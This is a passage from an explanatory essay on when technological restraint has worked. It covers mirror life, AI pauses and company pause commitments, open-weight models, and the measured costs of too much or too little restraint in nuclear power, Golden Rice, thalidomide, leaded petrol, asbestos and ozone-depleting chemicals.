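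There is still no binding international ban, and scientists disagree about how much of the research leading up to mirror life should stop. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, thinks a broad moratorium is premature. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he says that creating mirror organisms "lies far beyond the reach of present-day science". Others want research to stop well before a living cell, at components that would make one much easier to build. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

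So far, the effort has persuaded people to give up something that nobody could do and few needed. The real test will come if the technology becomes cheap or one of its parts proves valuable on its own.

### What the successes have in common

Restraint has worked best where people gave up little. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that past bans often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, succeeded partly because companies could sell substitutes. Violations could also be detected. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists found the increase in air measurements and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years.

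In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has studied three in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could provide $1–10 trillion a year in benefits and cost about a thousandth as much. Yet no country has done it, and opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented most experiments.

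AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear whether any company or official in the three cases was strongly tempted, because the benefits would have gone mostly to the public. A drug company that got its vaccine approved two months sooner would have saved many lives, but might not have earned much more. Nuclear weapons are better evidence that people can resist temptation, because a government that builds a bomb keeps the advantage for itself.

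Social norms seem to matter as much as formal penalties. A company that defied regulators by infecting volunteers with covid-19 would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Regulators also have more incentive to refuse than to approve, because people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but seldom notice the benefits lost when they refuse. Scher and colleagues hope to use social norms to deter dangerous AI research, since most researchers want respectable and legal careers.

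Norms that depend on a small profession can also collapse suddenly. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

Early voluntary restraint lasted longest when someone with money or legal power began enforcing it. Berg's moratorium became a condition of NIH grants within two years. The scientists' moratorium on H5N1 research ended after a year, but the US government later paused funding for similar work. The warning about mirror life led to a US ban on federal funding after 19 months. In each case the government was funding much of the research and had little to lose by withholding the money.

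### What the record leaves out

Secret violations make restraint look more successful than it is. Suppose governments adopt 100 bans, violators secretly break 20 of them from the start, and each secret programme has a 5% chance of exposure each year. After ten years, only about eight violations would have been exposed, so a historian would count about 92 bans that held instead of 80. The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted long enough to make these numbers plausible.

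Abandoned ideas distort the record in the other direction, because the weapons that countries decided against are less well known than the ones they built. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and he thinks there may be more. Among them are the physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and radiological "death dust", which three countries gave up. Suppose that people built 40 dangerous technologies and gave up 60, but only 15 of the 60 left any trace. Restraint would appear to have worked in 27% of cases (15 of 55), when the true figure was 60%.

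Many of the recorded cases may not be restraint. Maas lists nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous, and electric cars, which he says lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Poor batteries explain the decline of electric cars at least as well. He acknowledges that motives are hard to separate and that people sometimes gave up a technology because they thought it would not work. But he says observers also make the opposite mistake of assuming, after the fact, that any weapon a country declined to build must have been useless. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates its three investigated cases from a longer list that it calls merely plausible.

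We therefore cannot put a percentage on how often restraint works. The cases do show that people don't always build whatever is useful and possible. They give much less reason to expect a ban to hold perfectly, as it would have to if a single breach could end civilisation. The record also could not include a failure that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

### How a pause can backfire

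Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. Three concern the time lost: an economic slump that leads to conflict, longer exposure to other dangers, and the overhang discussed earlier. Most of the rest involve a few mechanisms, and the historical cases support some of these mechanisms much better than others.

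The best-supported concern about restraint is that it moves dangerous work to worse places. Bostrom warns that a pause might drive AI development underground, to less scrupulous countries, or into military programmes if governments exempt national security. All of this happened with biological weapons, and Iraq's nuclear programme continued in secret after the bombing. Civilian science has moved less, and the Harvard team that went to Britain ended up in a safer laboratory than its own. This is probably because governments can hide a large programme and protect the people who work on it, while most scientists want to publish.

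A pause may also fail to stop the dangerous work and instead produce paperwork and what Bostrom calls "safety theater". The gain-of-function pause is a partial example. It stopped some experiments, but a committee had to judge whether others counted, and the review system that followed considered very few. The problem is more that dangerous work is hard to define than that people cheat. AI Impacts expects this to be worse for AI, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

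Restraint can alert rivals to a technology's importance. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Secrecy is more likely to have this effect than an open treaty. This is hardly a danger for AI now, since every major government already knows AI is important.

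People who call for a pause too early may lose credibility. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. *Technology Speed Limits* judges that the letter seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught researchers a great deal. But the letter does not seem to have discredited the idea of slowing down, since in 2026 employees of the leading companies were themselves asking for tools to slow development. Similarly, after Asilomar, James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to think the alarm had been unjustified, yet biologists adopted other moratoriums later.

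Bostrom also fears that a pause could become a permanent ban. The pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research both ended, although the gain-of-function pause came back in a stricter form. Geoengineering better illustrates the danger. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also prevented the experiments that might show whether it is. If a pause stops the research needed to lift it, it can last indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should.

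The evidence is weakest for Bostrom's political warnings. He suggests that campaigns for a pause might radicalise some supporters, or lead companies to unite against their critics and push safety researchers aside. Arguments over gain-of-function research did become bitter and partisan, but mostly because of the pandemic. None of the six cases produced the totalitarian control apparatus he mentions. This is only limited reassurance, because none of them required governments to watch ordinary citizens, as a ban on something anyone could build at home would.

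### AI companies' promises

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause its work if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That November, critics cited the decision in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

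The critics' complaint is reasonable, because a promise to stop is worth little if the company withdraws it as stopping becomes more likely. But the race models would also predict the change, since a firm that stops alone still faces most of the danger. A company in that position will keep only the promises that put it at little disadvantage, such as Anthropic's two-week waiting period.

The biologists at Asilomar competed with one another, as AI companies do, and their moratorium still held. But they gave up only a few months of certain experiments, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded their research, soon made the rules binding. AI companies get their money from customers and investors who want better models, and no funder can require caution as a condition of support while giving up as little as NIH did. The nearest equivalent would be a law that binds every company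 at once.

Maas identifies features that helped people hold back in the past and are weak or missing in AI. Some abandoned technologies needed many years of work before they would have been useful, whereas each new AI model can be sold immediately. Others were run by a single institution that could cancel them, while dozens of companies and several governments are developing AI. Public dislike of a technology also helped in some cases. Training the most capable models does resemble making nuclear material in one respect, since both require large facilities and scarce equipment. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to be more useful as long as that remains true.

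### Open models

A company that pauses alone delays a technology only until a rival develops it. Its rivals now include anyone who publishes an open-weight model, which people can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed model available to the public, and that the best American one is about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

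If the developers of open models depend only on their own research, they would take about three months to catch up with a leader that stopped. If four-fifths of their progress comes from copying the leader, Gan's catch-up formula gives about six months. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released, so the true gap is probably somewhat longer, but it is still much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants for safety research. A law that bound only American companies would have the same limit, because the best open models are Chinese.

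Open models also make mistakes harder to correct. Inspectors could confirm that South Africa had dismantled its bombs because they could account for the nuclear material. Nobody can do the same for a file that thousands of people may have copied. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that once someone has trained a dangerous model, it is prohibitively difficult to verify that it has been completely deleted. The paper argues that restraint should therefore begin with weaker systems, including any that could speed up the development of dangerous models or that people could turn into dangerous models.

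That standard is demanding because it means restraining models while they are still useful and have harmed few people. Mirror life is the only one of the six cases in which people acted before anyone had the technology, and they had at least ten years' warning and little to give up. With AI, the warning may be a few months, and the models are already profitable.

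## What each error has cost

A restraint that everyone obeys can still do more harm than good. Economists and epidemiologists have estimated the harm in several cases of too much restraint and several of too little. Every estimate compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and most disputes are about what would have happened.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany had seventeen working reactors in March 2011, when a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within months the government had closed eight for good and promised to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of ten reactor closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants' output, then used it to predict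 what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

The closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of it, imports 10.2 and natural gas 8.3. Other plants, such as brown coal plants, made up the rest. Wind and solar power were growing fast, but in the main estimate they would have grown just as fast without the closures and would have replaced coal rather than nuclear power.

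Burning the extra fuel released 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It also released enough soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides to kill about 1,100 people a year, according to published estimates of the harm from large European coal plants' emissions. The table shows the whole account in billions of dollars a year. The last column favours closure by assuming that a life is worth $3 million instead of $7.9 million and that the risks of accidents and waste cost about ten times as much as most studies estimate.

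| Effect of the closures | Central estimate | Assumptions favouring closure |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Accident and waste risks avoided | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Net cost | about 12 | about 5 |

Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the policy. On their assumption that the reactors would otherwise have closed by 2032, the phase-out cost about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimates of the cost of Fukushima are about $750 billion, so the phase-out would be worth its cost only if Germany otherwise had at least a one-in-three chance of such an accident in that time. They cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of an accident that large every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the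 world's reactors, so its chance over 21 years was below 1% if its reactors were as safe as average.

The comparison looks similar when measured in lives. At 1,100 deaths a year, pollution would kill about 23,000 people over the 21 years. An accident with a 1% chance of happening would have to kill 2.3 million people to cause as many deaths on average. Most estimates of the eventual death toll from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster are in the thousands or tens of thousands.

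The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. When Jarvis and colleagues used pollution measured near the plants instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion a year. In the version they published in 2022, they estimate the total cost at €3–8 billion a year, using data up to 2019 and allowing that the phase-out may have sped up investment in renewable energy, as Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*. Even at €3 billion a year, the break-even chance of an accident would be roughly 9%.

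Other estimates of the deaths vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) finds 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives 24,000. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, points out that Jarvis and colleagues count only residents of Germany. Their estimate is therefore too low, because the pollution also crosses borders.

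Coal killed these people, so Germany's policy also restrained coal too little. A government that wanted to end both coal and nuclear power could have closed the coal plants first.

### Nuclear power in Japan and worldwide

Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. Utilities replaced them with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), compared regions where prices rose by different amounts and estimated that about 1,280 more people died in cold weather in 21 cities from 2011 to 2014 because heating cost more. Those cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure could be around 4,600. The evacuation around the plant led to roughly 1,200 deaths, mostly of old people, and the government has attributed one death to radiation.

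The main doubt is whether high electricity prices caused the deaths. The Japanese government was also urging people to save electricity, and *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that this campaign increased deaths on very hot days. The cause affects what the government should have done, because subsidies could have protected poor households from high prices even with the reactors closed.

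Kharecha and Hansen's *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. It assumes that coal would have replaced about 95% of nuclear power and gas the rest, and multiplies the electricity from each source by its death rate. Coal in Europe kills about 29 people per TWh, gas about 3 and nuclear power 0.07. By the same method, nuclear power killed about 4,900 people. The death rates for coal and gas could be four times too high or too low, so the number of deaths prevented might be from about half a million to 7 million. If gas had replaced all the nuclear power, the number prevented would be about a tenth of the main estimate.

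Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues disputed these conclusions in *Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions"* (2013), arguing that renewable energy and efficiency could cut emissions more effectively and that the paper understated deaths from Chernobyl. Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to Comment on "Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions"* (2013) that wind and solar power are too variable to replace plants that run continuously. Kharecha and Hansen have the stronger argument about the past, since renewables other than hydropower supplied only about 2% of the world's electricity in the 2000s. Their argument is weaker for decisions made today, because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper.

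An even larger estimate comes from *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), which studies the slowdown in nuclear plant construction after Chernobyl. Its preliminary finding, as reported in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, is that the accident led to 389 fewer plants and that people in democracies lost 318 million years of life because of dirtier air. This assumes that construction would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend, which is doubtful at least for the United States, where rising costs and slower growth in demand had ended new orders by the late 1970s.

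### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost about 1.4 million years of life in the decade after 2002 because the crop's approval was delayed.

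Theirs is a model of learning by waiting, in which a government can approve the crop now or hold off until it knows whether the crop does harm. In a simplified version, V is the value of the rice, G is the irreversible harm that critics fear, and q is the chance that the fear is unfounded. The answer arrives after 1/h years on average, and the government discounts the future at a rate r. Waiting is then better than immediate approval if

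G > V × (1 − q × h / (r + h)) / (1 − q)

With a 5% discount rate, an average wait of five years and even odds that the fear is unfounded, waiting makes sense only if the feared harm is more than 1.2 times the benefit. If the government is 90% sure that the fear is unfounded, the harm would have to be more than 2.8 times the benefit.

Wesseler and Zilberman infer from the delay that India acted as if Golden Rice would do at least $199 million of harm a year. They found no good evidence of such harm, so they take the figure as a measure of the power of the crop's opponents. But in doing so they are attributing the whole delay to opposition, including any part with other causes.

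Critics such as the anthropologist Glenn Stone replied that the crop was not ready. Field trials supported them. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that Golden Rice yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. Wesseler and Zilberman answered in *Golden Rice* (2016) that breeders had expected to finish by 2002 and that regulation had slowed them. Because each genetic change needed its own costly approval, developers worked on one version at a time.

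This is a fair reply, but it does not show that the rice would have been ready in 2002. If technical problems would have delayed it until 2010 anyway, opposition would account for less than a fifth of the estimated loss, because farmers adopt a new crop slowly at first. Critics also point out that the Philippines has reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means. Wesseler and Zilberman respond that supplements and better diets have been available for years, yet the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

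In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing the precautionary principle, and ordered growers to stop until the government had proved that the crop was safe and met all legal requirements.

### Thalidomide and the price of slow approval

Drug regulators have made both errors, and the better-known one is permitting thalidomide. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors linked it to birth defects. The drug caused severe defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy.

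Thalidomide never reached American pharmacies. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence of its safety was poor and refused to approve it. West Germany had about 5,000 affected births and the United States about 17, mostly from samples that doctors had handed out. At West Germany's rate per birth, the American figure would have been around 20,000. That estimate is probably too high, since Germans could buy the drug without a prescription, but the refusal prevented thousands of cases.

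Congress reacted in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and found that fewer than half that many actually appeared. He found little evidence that the drugs the law kept out were worse than those it let in. He estimated consumers' net loss at $250–350 million a year, about 6% of drug sales.

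Peltzman's critics noted that new drugs became rarer in other countries too, so the law could not explain the whole decline. Peltzman also judged drugs largely by how well they sold, which reflects doctors' beliefs about them rather than how well they worked. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) addressed the first problem by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which suggests that regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug. Thalidomide is weak evidence for the stricter requirement, since Kelsey had stopped it under the old law.

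From 1992 the FDA charged drug companies fees and used the money to hire more reviewers, which sped up approval. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the quicker decisions had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, so reviewers gained some of the speed by taking less care.

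The right balance differs between diseases. Companies usually have to show that a useless drug would produce a result as good as theirs by chance at most 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the threshold that would do patients the least harm overall. It was 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the usual 2.5% threshold is too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient for prostate cancer drugs.

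### Leaded petrol and asbestos

American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it made engines run more smoothly. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, and public-health experts warned against spreading a known poison through city streets. A federal committee found no good grounds for a ban, and for decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

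McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that lead exposure in early childhood had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or about 824 million points in total. They used national blood surveys and records of petrol use to reconstruct how much lead each generation had absorbed, then applied earlier findings on lead and IQ. The surveys began only in 1976, so they had to infer earlier exposure, and some of the lead came from paint and pipes. The link to IQ also comes mostly from observational studies, and poor children tend to absorb more lead and to have other disadvantages.

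Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021) found a cleaner test in American motor racing, which was exempt from the ban. After NASCAR switched to unleaded fuel in 2007, lead levels and deaths among old people fell in counties with racetracks, relative to other places.

Asbestos goes on killing people long after a ban because the cancers it causes usually take decades to appear. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that the dust was harmful, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999, and asbestos still kills about 5,000 people there each year. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented 34,000 cases of disease and saved €19 billion. By 1965, the link between asbestos and a rare cancer called mesothelioma was widely accepted. Asbestos causes most cases of mesothelioma,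 so those deaths are fairly easy to count. The estimate is less certain for lung cancer, which smoking also causes, and it does not subtract the people whom asbestos fireproofing saved.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields Earth from ultraviolet light. A few countries soon banned most CFC sprays, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

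Slaper, Velders and colleagues (1996) modelled how much skin cancer people in the United States and north-western Europe would get under different rules.

| Rules on ozone-depleting chemicals | Effect on skin cancer |
|---|---|
| None | Four times as common by 2100 |
| Montreal Protocol as first agreed in 1987 | Twice as common by 2100 |
| Protocol as amended in 1992 | Peaks at almost 10% above normal around 2060 |

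The last row shows roughly how much harm the years of permission did. The second row shows that the original treaty was far too weak, and that it succeeded because governments tightened it as evidence came in. The US Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that the strengthened treaty would prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

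These estimates of harm avoided are less certain than estimates of harm done. They assume that without the treaty, companies would have kept making more and more of the chemicals. But people would have noticed that they were getting sunburned faster, and governments would surely have acted at some point. The treaty's true benefit is the harm prevented by acting sooner, which is smaller than these estimates but probably still very large.

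### Why some victims are easier to see

The parents of a child harmed by thalidomide knew what had happened and which company to sue, but the family of a patient who died while a good drug awaited approval usually knew only that the disease had killed their relative. About 900,000 people die in Germany each year, and no doctor can identify the 1,100 whose deaths were caused by the reactor closures. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out.

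This can bias a regulator who fears blame. Suppose a drug has a chance p of saving a certain number of lives and a chance 1 − p of costing the same number. A regulator who cared equally about all the victims would approve it if p was above 50%. If the public blames the regulator for a death from an approved drug ten times as much as for a death from delay, approval is worth the risk only when

p > 10 × (1 − p)

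p > 91%

Such a regulator would turn down a drug with an 80% chance of saving a thousand people and a 20% chance of killing a thousand, even though approving it would save 600 lives on average.

The bias toward delay weakens when the people it harms organise. In October 1988 about a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand quicker access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures for drugs that treat life-threatening diseases.

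The victims of permitted technologies can be just as hard to see. Lead lowered the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, and most asbestos victims fell ill decades after they had breathed the dust. Harm seems to be easier to see when people can trace it to a single event. Most of the deaths that scientists expect from Chernobyl are statistical. The French physics magazine Reflets de la physique notes that researchers have directly observed the effect only on thyroid cancer in children, and estimate the other cancers with models. But Chernobyl was a single accident at a known time and place, whereas pollution deaths come from thousands of chimneys.

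Money also affects which harms get attention. Makarin and colleagues find that after Chernobyl, donations from fossil fuel interests became strongly associated with American legislators' votes against nuclear power. In Germany, the four companies that owned the reactors also owned fossil fuel plants, which earned more after the reactors closed. Jarvis and colleagues think this may have reduced the companies' opposition to the closures.

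A regulator who reacts mainly to visible accidents would handle an unprecedented catastrophe badly. The bias that delays useful medicines would offer little protection, because no earlier victims would have put pressure on the regulator.

### What limited harms show about catastrophes

Humanity survived all of these mistakes and could correct them. Doctors traced the birth defects to thalidomide, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Some of this was luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs. He thought that if industry had used bromine compounds instead, a severe ozone hole could have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone understood the cause.

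Supporters of permission see the record as evidence that societies learn from their mistakes. They can also point out that the nuclear closures killed people because voters and politicians treated a limited danger as unlimited. On this view, anyone who wants to restrain a technology should have to show that its dangers are different from earlier ones, because the harm from restraint has been measured, while the catastrophe is hypothetical.

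Supporters of restraint reply that an average over past cases is almost useless for judging the risk of human extinction, which could not appear among those cases. If each major new technology carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, a hundred of them would probably pass without a catastrophe. But the expected death toll from each would be 8.2 million, more than four times the number of lives that Kharecha and Hansen estimate nuclear power saved in four decades.

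That argument is sound, but its conclusion depends entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the average death toll falls to 82,000, which ordinary benefits can easily outweigh. A record of a hundred technologies without a catastrophe is consistent with either figure.

Nuclear power shows how much a small chance of a very large disaster can matter. Kharecha and Hansen leave out deaths from the spread of nuclear weapons because they see no meaningful way to estimate them. If civilian reactors had raised the chance of a war that killed a billion people by 0.2 percentage points, the expected deaths would offset all the lives the reactors saved. Nobody knows whether the reactors had an effect that large, or any effect at all.

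The cases are better evidence about how quickly governments act on a warning. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, about fifty between the deaths in New Jersey and the first American limits on lead in petrol, and a century between the inspectors' report on asbestos and Britain's full ban. Thalidomide's maker withdrew it from the West German market within two weeks of a doctor's warning, but the damage was obvious by then. Most of these responses would have come too late for a technology that could do irreversible harm within a few years of its arrival.
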